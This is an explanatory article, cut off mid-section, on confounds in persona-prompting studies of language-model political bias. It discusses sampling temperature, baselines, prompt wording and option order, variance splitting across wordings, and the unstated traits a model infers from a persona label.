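# Confounds in persona-prompting studies of language model bias

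## What persona-prompting studies measure and how they can mislead

Persona prompting means instructing a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to answer as a described person. A researcher gives the model a line such as "You are a lifelong Republican", asks it some questions, then repeats the questions with a different description. Social scientists and computer scientists use the method to look for prejudice in models, to try out surveys before paying human respondents, and to simulate experiments on people. When the answers change with the persona, researchers often conclude that the model or the people it imitates are biased. That may be true, but the answers alone are rarely enough to show it.

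Suppose a researcher shows a model the summary of a study which found that stricter gun laws reduce killings, and asks whether the evidence is strong or weak. The model answers "weak" more often when the prompt opens with "You are a Republican" than when an otherwise identical prompt opens with "You are a Democrat". The model may be weighing the evidence in a partisan way, but at least six other things could produce the same difference.

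Measured results look much like the gun-control illustration. Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, gave six small models 7,730 tweets from the start of the war in Ukraine and asked how likely "a typical social media user" would be to endorse each one, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the tweets used a persuasion technique such as name-calling or an appeal to fear. In two further conditions, the researchers replaced "typical" with "left-leaning" or "right-leaning" and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. For the tweets with a persuasion technique, the average score was 2.41 for the left-leaning persona and 3.43 for the right-leaning one. For the other tweets, the averages were 3.36 and 3.43. These results could mean either that the models portrayed right-leaning people as easier to sway or that the persuasive tweets happened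 to take positions that suit the right. Antelmi and colleagues treat the score only as a stated response, not as a sign of changed belief.

### How a model answers in character

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ), where w₁…wₙ are the tokens so far. The software then samples, or randomly draws, one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of sampling, the same question can get different answers on different runs. Many current models write out long reasoning before the final answer, and a persona can affect that reasoning too.

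A setting called temperature controls how much a model's sampled answers vary. At 1, each token comes up as often as the model's probabilities imply; near 0, the most likely token comes up almost every time. Suppose a model gives "strong" a probability of 60% as a Democrat and 30% as a Republican, and "weak" the remainder. At temperature 1, a hundred runs of each prompt would yield about 60 and 30 answers of "strong". Near 0, they would yield 100 and none, so a moderate difference would look total. If the probabilities were 90% and 60%, a temperature near 0 would hide the difference, because both prompts would yield "strong" every time. Antelmi and colleagues used 0.01, while *I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024) used 1.0 and repeated every question 100 times. Either choice is defensible, but the resulting effect sizes are not directly comparable.

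The probabilities come from two stages of training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which includes what Republicans wrote, what their opponents wrote about them, and many poll reports, novels and jokes. To predict this text well, the model has to continue differently after a Republican speaker than after a Democratic one. In the second stage, called instruction training or post-training, developers use sample conversations and ratings of replies to turn the text predictor into something that answers requests. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as teaching the model one character, the helpful Assistant, after the first stage has equipped it to play many. The stages can push opinions in different directions. In an older comparison, which Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language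 Models* summarises, models trained only on text leaned towards the views of less educated, poorer or more conservative Americans, while models with added training on human feedback leaned towards those of liberal, educated and better-off ones.

A persona prompt is extra text near the start of the input, usually in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that come before the user's question. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged but shifts the output probabilities, because they depend on the preceding text. Persona prompts vary widely in how much they specify. Antelmi and colleagues supplied one adjective. The Republican prompt in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) also lists the persona's convictions, among them "individual liberty, free markets, and limited government", so a model that defends free markets in that role is partly following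 instructions. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) adapted short profiles of real individuals, with their demographics, politics and personality traits, and drew five votes from each persona on every question to reduce sampling noise.

A prompt such as "a Republican" leaves open which Republican is answering. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model never picks an object and only generates replies that fit its earlier ones. If the player asks for the final reveal a second time, the model may name a different object. A hundred runs of a persona prompt are therefore neither a hundred respondents nor one respondent asked a hundred times. The model's Assistant persona can also persist alongside the assigned one. Lu and colleagues observed that models given roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer or researcher, typically took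 on the role while still identifying themselves as an AI.

Some similar-looking experiments describe the user without assigning the model a persona. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), AI agents cited sources further to the right when given a stored note that the user was a Republican, a shift of roughly one swapped source in every five answers. Of the six models, only GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra showed a significant shift individually. Tailoring sources to a reader is different from portraying that reader, so such results bear only indirectly on persona prompts.

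### From a difference in answers to a claim about bias

What these studies measure is the persona effect: the change in a model's answers when the persona changes and the question does not. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, give it an exact form for questions with two possible answers, A and B. For a question q and persona prompt P, they take the log odds

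z(q, P) = log p(A | q, P) − log p(B | q, P)

and subtract the value under one persona from the value under the other. With the invented figures above, the log odds of "strong" are log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 for the Democrat and log(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85 for the Republican, a persona effect of about 1.25. Reading the probabilities directly like this avoids the exaggeration that a low sampling temperature introduces. It does not settle what the number means, which Zhou and colleagues call the hard part; getting the answers to move is easy.

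A comparison of two personas cannot even show which of them moved. For that a researcher needs a no-persona baseline, the same questions put to the same model with no persona prompt. The tweets without persuasion techniques show why. Someone comparing only the left-leaning and right-leaning averages, 3.36 and 3.43, would conclude that the persona hardly matters. But the "typical" user's average was 2.92, so either political label raised endorsement by about half a point. (Strictly, "a typical social media user" is itself a thin persona. Dong and colleagues used a true baseline, with no persona at all.)

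Suppose the effect is real and the baseline is in place. "Bias" can still refer to three claims, and they need different evidence.

One possible explanation is that training has left the model with an unfair or false picture of Republicans, which the role brings out. This kind of prejudice can also appear without a role. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) had models judge whether the same political statements were true, with and without the speaker's party. For Llama2-70b, now an old model, adding the party raised accuracy on Democrats' statements from 0.48 to 0.74 and lowered it on Republicans' statements from 0.60 to 0.57.

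A researcher might instead mean that Republicans hold the opinion, and that the model is an adequate stand-in for them. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study in the journal *Justice Quarterly*, found that liberals and conservatives differ in how effective they believe guns are for self-defence, and that the difference is larger among the more educated. A model that reproduced this gap would be portraying people accurately, and it would be odd to blame the model for it. To find out whether a model does reproduce it, the researcher has to compare the model's answers with people's. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) made this kind of comparison by giving conservative participants and models with conservative profiles the same headline-rating task. Silicon samples, in which a model answers a survey from the profiles of many respondents, also depend on the model's answers matching people's.

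The remaining claim is that the Republican prompt biases the reasoning itself, so that the model reasons from the evidence in a way that favours what a Republican would like to be true. This is the most interesting of the three claims, but a rating gives it the least support. "Weak" is an opinion that can't be checked against a correct answer, and the model could produce it from the words "Republican" and "gun control" without using anything in the study.

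### Motivated reasoning in people and in models

When people show this kind of bias, psychologists call it motivated reasoning. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from a 1990 paper by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular conclusion, such as the one their party holds. The distinction concerns how people handle evidence, so a partisan with a directional goal can still reach the correct conclusion by luck.

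In one of the human experiments that Pate and colleagues replicated, participants read about a 2007 US energy law. The experimenters warned some of them that they would have to justify their party affiliation, which encourages a directional goal, and others that they would have to justify their opinion, which encourages accuracy. The first warning moved people towards their party's position, while the second made no difference compared with giving no cue. Pate and colleagues ran this study and three others on ten models without personas. No model's averages correlated strongly with the human averages, and only three models answered often enough to be scored on all four studies. Adding demographic profiles to one of the studies did not produce a match either. The selection leaned towards small and inexpensive models, so the result may not carry over to the strongest ones. Still, it is evidence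 against the idea that models show human-style motivated reasoning whenever a prompt gives them a cue, and it gives researchers reason to examine the persona itself when a partisan shift does appear.

Motivation is hard to isolate even in people. A Republican who doubts the gun study may have read several others that point the opposite way, and it is reasonable to doubt a surprising result. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, Hubeny and his colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning over 600 Americans to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, so that the groups would not differ in their prior beliefs. Putting the word "Republican" in a prompt cannot separate motives from beliefs in this way, because the word implies beliefs, habits and motives all at once.

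It is doubtful that a model wants anything, so the more neutral term "reasoning distortion" is useful for models. It means a change in how the model reasons from evidence to a conclusion, in favour of what the persona would like to be true.

### Rival explanations of the gun-control ratings

A confound is something other than the supposed cause that varies with it and could produce the same result. In experiments on people, random assignment deals with most confounds. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, show why this does not work for simulated people. They varied the price of groceries in prompts to a GPT model and asked what the shopper had paid last time. The model gave higher past prices when today's price was higher, although today's price cannot affect an earlier purchase. The simulated shopper's history comes from the prompt, so changing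 the price can also change that history, which for a human shopper is fixed before the experiment begins.

A party label leads a model to fill in far more unstated details than a price does. In at least some systems, even a user's view on one topic can affect answers on another. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) varied the user's identity and scored answers on gun control from 0 (free access to guns) to 10 (strict control). Grok's answers averaged 3.08 for users who presented as strongly pro-life and between 4.5 and 5.3 for every other group. The other systems showed almost no such difference.

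For the gun-control ratings, the candidates are these:

| Explanation | How it would produce the lower rating | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | The rating depends on a phrase such as "lifelong", or on how the prompt lays out the options | The gap shrinks or reverses under a rewording with the same meaning |
| Added traits | The model fills in unstated traits, such as owning a gun or living in the country | The gap shrinks when both prompts fix those traits at the same values |
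| Caricature | The portrayal exaggerates what distinguishes Republicans from others | The gap is wider than the one between real Republicans and Democrats |
| Recalled opinion | The model repeats the stance that its training text associates with Republicans | The rating follows the topic and barely moves when the study's methods improve |
| Default of the model | The model already leans towards gun control with no persona | The Democrat's ratings match the no-persona baseline, and only the Republican's depart from it |
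| Imitated incompetence | The model portrays the Republican as a poor judge of research | Errors also appear on neutral topics and on studies that favour gun rights |
| Reasoning distortion | The model treats evidence differently depending on which side it helps | Errors run in the persona's favour, even on questions with a fixed right answer |

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) set a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent, all running on Llama 3.2, to debate gun violence. The neutral agent and the Democrat agreed on gun control throughout, while the Republican moved somewhat towards their position and then hardened its opposition. If a model's neutral position coincides with the Democrat's, the gap between the two partisan personas is largely the distance between the model's default and its portrayal of a Republican. One researcher could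 report that gap as Republican bias, and another could report the same numbers as a liberal bias in the model.

Whether an item in the table counts as a confound depends on the claim being tested. Caricature invalidates conclusions about real Republicans, but it is the finding for someone studying prejudice in models. Recalled opinion may not harm a forecast of survey answers, but it invalidates a claim about reasoning. The explanations can also combine. For example, a model might assume that the Republican persona lacks schooling and then portray people without schooling as bad at statistics, so the imitated incompetence would result from the added trait.

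Imitated incompetence and reasoning distortion are the hardest pair to separate, because either can make the Republican persona misjudge a sound study that supports gun control. They would produce different results when the evidence supports gun rights, or when the study is about a neutral topic such as skin cream. To separate them, a crossed design shows each persona evidence for and against its side, on both political and neutral topics.

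## Effects of prompt wording, order and analysis choices

A crossed design helps only if the difference between personas would still appear under another reasonable prompt. A researcher who wants a model to answer as a Republican must choose how to phrase the instruction, how to order the persona's other details, how to label the answer options and whether to show sample answers. Each of these choices can change the model's answers, so a persona effect may come partly from these choices rather than the persona.

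### How the prompt introduces the persona

Researchers have no standard way to write a persona prompt. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) looked at the prompts in 47 earlier papers. Thirty of the papers assigned the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), 14 used the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and 4 used a mock interview in which the persona has already answered questions about its gender and race. To signal the persona's demographic group, some papers used plain words, some used form-like labels ("a person of gender 'female'"), and a few gave only a name such as "Ms. Garcia".

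Lutz and colleagues combined each of the three formats with each of the three kinds of signal, wrote two phrasings of each combination and tested them on five open models. In one task, the models wrote self-descriptions as personas with 15 combinations of race and gender. The researchers counted marked words, which occur significantly more often in one group's descriptions than in those of a White or male reference group, and measured how much the count varied between groups. In all five models, the count varied less with interviews than with direct instructions, and less with names than with explicit descriptions. Changing the phrasing, for example from "Act as" to "You are", made no significant difference.

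Prompt format could have a very large effect. When the prompt began "Think of a" and named the group explicitly, a language detector classed 98.8% of the Hispanic personas' self-descriptions from the model OLMo-2-32B as non-English. With the interview format, it classed none as non-English. A researcher who tried only one of these formats would have reported either an obvious stereotype or no problem.

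Smaller differences between groups are not always more accurate. Lutz and colleagues prefer them in self-descriptions because they see little evidence that race and gender alone distinguish how real people describe themselves. But real groups differ in their survey answers, so the researchers compared the models' answers to 100 survey questions with people's answers, using the Wasserstein distance. This measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one set of answers into the other. The interview format helped slightly here too. In the best model, the average distance was 0.14 for direct, explicit prompts and 0.12 for the matching interviews, compared with 0.25 for random answers.

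Changing the format can also change the person the model portrays. The study used the surname Jeanbaptiste to signal a Black American, and the prompt stated that he lived in the United States, but one response portrayed him as a history enthusiast from Paris.

### The order of facts about a respondent

Silicon samples need longer prompts, because each simulated respondent has a whole profile. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested how well models predict individual Americans' positions on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a survey with more than 17,000 respondents. (Their draft is unfinished. They put the number of models at 18 in the abstract but list about 30 in the tables, most of them small or old.)

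The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, matched the respondent's real answer 72% of the time. Always guessing the majority answer also gets many respondents right, so Shor and colleagues calculated the proportionate reduction in error, (E₁ − E₂)/E₁, where E₁ is the number of mistakes from guessing the majority answer and E₂ is the number the model makes. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.35, which means it made about a third fewer mistakes than guessing the majority answer would.

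To find out which characteristics drove the predictions, the researchers fitted the same regressions to the real and the generated answers. The models relied heavily on party on every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately. In every model that Shor and colleagues broke down by party, the median error in estimated support was larger for Republicans than for Democrats. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was about 29 points for Republicans and 10 for Democrats. A researcher who compares a Republican persona with a Democratic one may therefore be comparing a poor portrayal with a fairly good one.

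Some researchers hope that synthetic respondents will stand in for groups that pollsters struggle to reach. Shor and colleagues conclude that performance deteriorates for such groups, but their results for GPT-3.5-Turbo are more mixed. The model correctly predicted which side Black Republicans favored on only 15 of the 30 issues, compared with 24 for all Republicans. Yet its average error in estimating support was slightly smaller for Black Republicans (27 points versus 30). The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, too few to establish which side had the majority on a close issue.

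The researchers then gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the demographic and ideological details of 200 respondents in 100 random orders, without changing the facts or wording. On the abortion item about rape, incest and danger to the mother's life, estimated support ranged from 21% to 41% depending on the order. The range was at least 10 percentage points on 13 of the 30 issues and never less than about 6. Support for a ban on assault rifles ranged from 50% to 59%, so changing the order could turn an apparent even split into a clear majority.

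Those ranges compare the most extreme of 100 orders. A typical order was much closer to the average, with standard deviations between 1.3 and 4.0 points. Part of that spread may be sampling noise, because 200 simulated respondents can answer the same prompt differently on a second run. But noise cannot explain all of it. On the abortion item above, where average support was 31%, independent random draws would produce a standard deviation of at most 3.3 points, and the observed one was 4.0. The effect of order may differ in current models, since GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old.

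The figures also measure overall support, not the gap between parties. If one order raised support by ten points among both Democrats and Republicans, it would distort a poll's estimate of support but not a comparison of personas.

### Answer options, examples and answer format

The same reasoning applies to the order and labels of the answer options. In 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner asked language models questions from the American Community Survey. According to Shor and colleagues' summary, the models tended to favour the option labelled "A". Once the researchers randomised the order, the answers were close to uniformly random, regardless of model size.

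Whether a preference for "A" matters in a persona study depends on the scale. Zhou and colleagues contrast the log odds, z, under two prompts that differ in a single attribute, such as a higher or lower tolerance for risk:

d = z(question, persona value 1) − z(question, persona value 2)

If the label "A" adds the same amount b to both log odds, z₁ and z₂, the bias cancels in their difference, because (z₁ + b) − (z₂ + b) = z₁ − z₂.

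A bias toward one option label changes the gap between personas in percentage points, even though it cancels in log odds. In the earlier gun-study illustration, the Democrat answered "strong" 60% of the time and the Republican 30%, a contrast of about 1.25 in log odds. Suppose the label "A" adds 1 to the log odds of whichever answer carries it. If "strong" is option A, the figures become 80% and 54%, so both personas call the evidence strong more often than not. If "strong" is option B, they become 36% and 14%, and both usually call it weak. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 26 in the first case and 22 in the second, while the contrast in log odds stays at 1.25.

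If the label affects one persona's answers more than the other's, the contrast between them changes too. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by reversing the options in 13 versions of their models. The contrasts in the two orders correlated at between 0.71 and 0.94, and between 3% and 15% of their squared size differed between orders. Position bias therefore mostly cancelled out, but results from a single order still contain some error.

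Sample answers in the prompt create a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues put four sample answers before each question, in the order B, A, B, A, to avoid favouring either letter. Shor and colleagues cite older work in which just reordering such examples raised a model's accuracy from chance to nearly the best then available.

The answer format also matters. Researchers can read the probabilities of the options directly or let the model write answers and count them. Zhou and colleagues caution that the two methods can give different results. Probabilities can also be concentrated on one option far more than human opinion is. In Lutz and colleagues' survey task, Llama-3.3-70B gave one option a probability above 99.9% in 88% of cases. It was good at identifying a group's majority view, but its answers were further from the human distribution than random answers were.

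### Splitting the variance between persona and wording

An invented experiment shows how to separate harmless effects of wording from harmful ones. Two personas rate the gun study under four versions of the role instruction, and the table gives the percentage of "strong" ratings. We treat the percentages as exact to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Role instruction | Democrat | Republican | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
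| "You are a ..." | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| "Think of a ..." | 59 | 47 | 12 |
| Mock interview | 70 | 44 | 26 |
| Form-like profile | 43 | 47 | −4 |

The overall average is 50. The Democrat averages 58 and the Republican 42, so the persona moves the rating by 8 points in either direction. Squaring this deviation and adding it up over the eight cells gives 8 × 8² = 512. The four wordings average 45, 53, 57 and 45, which deviate from 50 by −5, 3, 7 and −5. They contribute 2 × (25 + 9 + 49 + 25) = 216. The remainder is the interaction, the part of the persona effect that depends on the wording. It is 7, −2, 5 and −10 for the Democrat, with the signs reversed for the Republican, and contributes 2 × (49 + 4 + 25 + 100) = 356.

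Of the total of 1,084, the persona accounts for 47%, the wording for 20% and the interaction for 33%. The wording's 20% does not affect a comparison of personas, because it raises or lowers both together. The interaction does affect the comparison, because it makes the gap between personas depend on the wording. A researcher who used the form-like profile would find the Republican slightly more impressed by the study than the Democrat, while one who used "You are a" would report a gap nearly twice the average of 16.

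Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, split real data in a similar way. They built three text games with the same stages and types of action but different stories, about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. Three models, all now old, played them with ten personas describing styles of learning. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much variance as the persona did in the shares of actions spent on reading, talking and running tests. Story and persona also interacted strongly. A classifier trained to recognise the personas from their behaviour in one story was right only 10.4% of the time in another, compared with 10% for guessing. Changing the story is a bigger intervention than rewording a role instruction, so these ratios probably overstate the effect of wording alone.

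### Persona effects that survive a new wording or a new model

Zhou and colleagues tested how far persona effects carry over to new questions. They measured the contrast d for 57 attributes, from age and country to religious belief, in seven small open models, each before and after instruction training. They then tried to predict the contrasts on 45 held-out questions. Their score is Q² = 1 − (squared prediction error)/(squared size of the contrasts), so a perfect prediction scores 1 and a prediction of no persona effect scores 0.

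Within a model, the trained version's effects were fairly predictable from the untrained version's. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the untrained version's effect on the same new question by a single number for the whole model, which predicted the trained version's effects with scores of about 0.62 to 0.79. After they accounted for all sources of uncertainty, using separate multipliers for each attribute and type of question improved the prediction significantly in only two models, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. A single number can be too crude because training can strengthen some effects and weaken others. In OLMo-3, the first stage of instruction training strengthened the effects for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type but weakened the effects of gender on all three types.

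Predictions were less accurate across models. When Zhou and colleagues used the effects in one trained model, rescaled by a single number, to predict those in another, the median score was 0.47. The highest score, 0.70, came from two models that share the same untrained version. A persona's effects in one model therefore partly predict its effects in another, but they still need to be measured in each model.

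The effect of rewording differed by model. The original template addressed the model as the persona and asked which option it would choose. The new one described a respondent in the third person and asked what that respondent would select. When Zhou and colleagues reused the old effects without adjustment, the scores were between 0.69 and 0.81 in five of the six trained models they tested, but only 0.28 in Qwen3. Multiplying all of Qwen3's effects by one number raised its score to 0.81, so the new wording had mainly changed how strong the effects were. In OLMo-3, rescaling did not help, but re-estimating the attributes raised the score from 0.70 to 0.75, so the wording had changed which attributes mattered most. Longer prompts made a bigger difference than rewording. A single trait inserted into a full profile kept only 2% to 10% of its original effect in the untrained models, though the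 researchers could not tell whether the other facts, the length of the prompt or the trait's position was responsible.

Some persona effects are much more stable. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) simulated a hospital department in which one AI agent chaired the discussion of published spinal cases and made the final decision. On a subset of ten cases, an autocratic chair chose immediate surgery 37 percentage points more often than a chair with no persona, and an avoidant chair 57 points less often. The differences were +50 and −50 after the rules were reworded, and +30 and −50 when another model made the decision. A consultative persona, which had no effect on these cases at first, lowered the rate by 20 points after rewording and by 10 after the change of model. Each replication had only one run per case and persona, so the exact sizes mean little, but the two strong effects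 kept their direction.

The content of the prompts helps to explain why. Bai and colleagues told the autocratic chair to rule quickly and reject objections, and the avoidant one to seek further evidence. When they described only the personality, the autocratic persona kept 57% of its effect and the avoidant persona 76%. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their games. The personas that behaved consistently across stories were those whose descriptions named an available action, such as learning through conversation. Removing those words from one such description while keeping its psychological content cut the persona's consistency by 95%.

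An effect may survive every rewording of a prompt because every version told the model what to do. The researcher has then measured instruction-following rather than bias. "You are a Republican" doesn't tell the model what to do, so its wording is more likely to affect the result. If the effect still survives rewording, it is more informative about bias.

### Repeated generations are not extra respondents

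Researchers sometimes run the same prompt thousands of times, but this only gives a more precise estimate of one model's probability distribution over answers to that prompt. It is not equivalent to surveying thousands of people, whose average answer is informative about a population because it covers differences in what they know, what they have lived through and how they read the question.

In the invented experiment, 10,000 generations per persona under "You are a" would give a gap of 30 ± 1.3 points. This interval is correct for that prompt, but it is far from the average gap of 16 points. Treating each generation as a participant causes the same problem in significance tests. With 10,000 generations per persona, a gap of 1.4 points around the 50% mark is statistically significant, and almost any change to a prompt could produce a gap that large.

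Giving each generation its own profile, as in a silicon sample, adds variety. But all the simulated respondents still share a model and a template, and adding more profiles does not remove errors common to all the respondents.

Agreement between runs does not show that an answer is reliable. In their main experiment, Bai and colleagues ran each of 20 cases three times. All three runs gave the same decision in 50% of cases when the chair had no persona, 85% when it was autocratic and 90% when it was avoidant. But the autocratic and avoidant chairs each gave the same decision in nearly every case, so their runs would often agree by chance. Three decisions drawn at random from the autocratic chair's record would agree 81% of the time, and three from the avoidant chair's record would agree 86% of the time.

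### How analysts' choices change the conclusion

Researchers also choose the model, its settings and how to present a questionnaire. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested the effect of a few such choices by simulating 85 people in 252 ways. These people had completed two psychological scales, one on the belief that people get what they deserve and one comparing gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. The configurations combined nine models, several settings for temperature or reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the items (all together, one scale at a time or one item at a time).

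The two scales correlated at 0.26 among the real participants. In the simulations the correlation ranged from −0.26 to 0.71, so researchers using different defensible methods could have reported a strong positive relationship, none or a negative one. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 with full demographic detail and items presented one at a time. With everything else the same, a temperature of 1.5 gave −0.18 and a temperature of 0.5 gave 0.00. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because a correlation from 85 simulated people has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way, but the full range across the simulations is too wide for chance alone.

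Cummins also looked for a configuration that did well on every measure but found none. Configurations that ranked the participants relatively well often reproduced the spread of answers poorly, and accuracy on one scale's distribution did not predict accuracy on the other's. So a researcher cannot validate a set-up on one question and assume it will work on another. The average correlation over all configurations was 0.21, close to the human figure, but this is one result for one pair of scales.

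He recommends two tools that psychologists already use. A specification curve plots the result under every plausible configuration, so readers can see how many support the conclusion. With preregistration, researchers commit to a configuration before the main run and record the ones they tried and rejected.

### Treating wordings as a random sample

Persona studies can sample prompt wordings the way a pollster samples people. The researcher writes many acceptable versions of the role instruction, draws a random set and uses the same set for every persona. The researcher also reverses the answer options in half the runs and randomizes the order of profile facts. The analysis estimates the average persona effect and how much it varies between wordings. The margin of error depends on the number of wordings as well as the number of runs.

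With W wordings and n runs per persona under each, the variance of the estimated gap is

σ²/W + s²/(W × n)

where σ² is the variance of the true gap from one wording to another and s² is the variance from sampling one answer per persona. The invented gaps of 30, 12, 26 and −4 give a σ² of about 237 squared points, and s² is about 4,700. With one wording and 10,000 runs, the standard error is 15.4 points, nearly all of it from the choice of wording. Twenty wordings with 50 runs each bring it down to about 4 points, with a tenth as many runs. Four wordings are too few. Their average gap of 16 has a 95% confidence interval from −8.5 to 40.5, so the experiment in the table would not even establish which persona gives the higher rating.

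This sampling takes little compute for one question but a lot for a whole study. Two personas, 20 wordings, 50 questions, both option orders and 10 runs of each combination make 40,000 answers, and each may include long reasoning. After changing the template, Zhou and colleagues needed about 36,700 prompts to re-estimate their 57 attributes for one pair of untrained and trained models, using 64 questions per attribute.

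Researchers also have no list of all reasonable wordings to sample from. Twenty paraphrases by one author, or by one language model, will resemble each other, so the margin of error applies only to prompts of that kind. Lutz and colleagues found that results differed little between the two phrasings of a template but a lot between formats, so a sample that varies only the phrasing would make a persona effect look more stable than it is.

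## What a model fills in when a persona names only a few traits

When a persona specifies only a party, the model fills in other traits, such as region, religion, income, education and perhaps gun ownership. Replacing "Republican" with "Democrat" changes all these assumptions at once, and possibly also what the model infers about why the question is being asked. The gap between the two personas may therefore have little to do with party, even if it persists across twenty wordings and both option orders. A researcher who attributes the whole gap to party has confounded party with the other assumptions that changed with the label.

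The traits a model fills in can have little to do with the one the persona names. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models that a user liked or disliked risk, then asked questions such as whether the user would pick a phone case in "vivid tangerine" or "muted pewter". Changing the user's stated attitude to risk also shifted unrelated choices in all 13 models they tested.

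### A pricing experiment with simulated shoppers

The grocery experiment by Gui and Toubia, in which today's price altered the price a simulated shopper remembered, was part of a larger comparison with people. The researchers set each of 40 supermarket products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price, and had GPT-4o-mini decide 50 times at each price whether to buy. They asked 991 Americans the same question, with a randomly drawn price for each product. As prices rose, the people bought less, while the simulated shoppers bought more at first and then less, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

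When asked to fill in other missing details, the model gave higher-priced products a higher-priced competitor and a later expiry date. A simulated discount therefore also implies a cheaper competitor and an earlier expiry date, so a sensible shopper might well not buy the discounted product.

Gui and Toubia write the decision as Y = βD + U, where D is the price, β its causal effect and U everything else that affects the purchase. If an experimenter draws prices at random for real shoppers, D carries no information about U, and a regression of Y on D recovers β. A model that infers U from D produces data in which the same regression gives

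β + Cov(U, D)/Var(D)

If a high price suggests that the goods are fresh and competing products are expensive, the second term is positive. When it outweighs the true negative effect of price, raising the price appears to raise demand.

Gui and Toubia blame the prompt more than the model. "The product is priced at $5" could mean that an experimenter set the price to $5 or that the shopper happened to find the product at $5. The shopper's behavior differs between the two cases, and no model, however capable, can give both answers to one prompt.

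### Why randomising the prompt does not randomise the person

Unlike patients in a clinical trial, simulated people such as the shopper with the changeable price history do not have their traits before the experiment assigns them a treatment.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, put this difference into a formula. Let L be the traits in the prompt, X the unstated traits, A the experimental condition and Y the answer. For traits with a finite number of values, a trial on people measures

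Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] × P(X = x | L)

whereas the simulation produces

Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] × P(X = x | A = a, L)

The two expressions differ only in the final term, which gives the proportion of each kind of person. In the simulation, those proportions depend on the condition, so the researcher compares two different populations.

In the society that produced the training text, upbringing, region and religion influence both a person's party and their opinion of gun research, so party and opinion would be correlated even if joining a party changed nobody's mind. Randomly assigning real people to parties would remove those influences on party, but randomly assigning prompts does not, because the model still infers a likely upbringing from the word "Republican", and an opinion from that upbringing. Randomly assigning prompts does establish the effect of the word on the output, which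 is different from the effect of party on a person.

Lin and colleagues looked for such changes of population with negative controls, which are outcomes that the treatment cannot affect. They gave simulated Americans an age and a sex, showed them a leading statement that favoured one answer to a political question, and asked in separate branches of the conversation about matters such as race and citizenship. Answers across these controls differed substantially between conditions, even though reading a sentence does not change anyone's race. Some of the controls are less convincing, such as stated ideology, which a leading statement could also change in a real person.

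In a persona study even race and income won't serve as negative controls, because real Republicans and Democrats differ in both. Whether the filled-in traits count as an error then depends on what the researcher wants to know, as some invented figures show. Suppose the model's rating of the gun study depends on party and on whether it takes the persona to own a gun:

| Persona | "Strong" if gun owner | "Strong" if not | Share taken to own a gun | "Strong" overall |
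|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 28% | 68% | 20% | 60% |
| Republican | 22% | 62% | 80% | 30% |

The overall gap is 30 points, but between personas with the same gun ownership it is only 6. The other 24 points come from ownership, which differs by 60 percentage points between the personas and changes the rating by 40 points. These ownership rates represent how strongly each label shifts the model toward treating the persona as a gun owner, even if the model doesn't treat the persona as definitely owning or not owning a gun in a given run.

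Suppose that 45% of real Republicans and 20% of real Democrats own guns, and that the model's ratings for each kind of person are correct. A survey of real people would find 44% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats calling the study strong, a gap of 16 points. The simulated gap of 30 points is too large as a description of the two groups, because the simulated Republicans included too many gun owners, and it is even further off as an estimate of the effect of party. Drawing more answers from the model would not correct either error. The unstated traits need to appear in their true proportions to estimate the group difference, and in equal proportions in both groups to estimate the effect of party.

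### Labels, names, backstories and interviews

Researchers can signal identity without an explicit label, but every signal also conveys other information. A first name, for example, suggests class as well as race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared several signals in requests for medical, legal and salary advice. The signals described the user rather than assigning the model a persona, so the results apply to persona prompts only by analogy.

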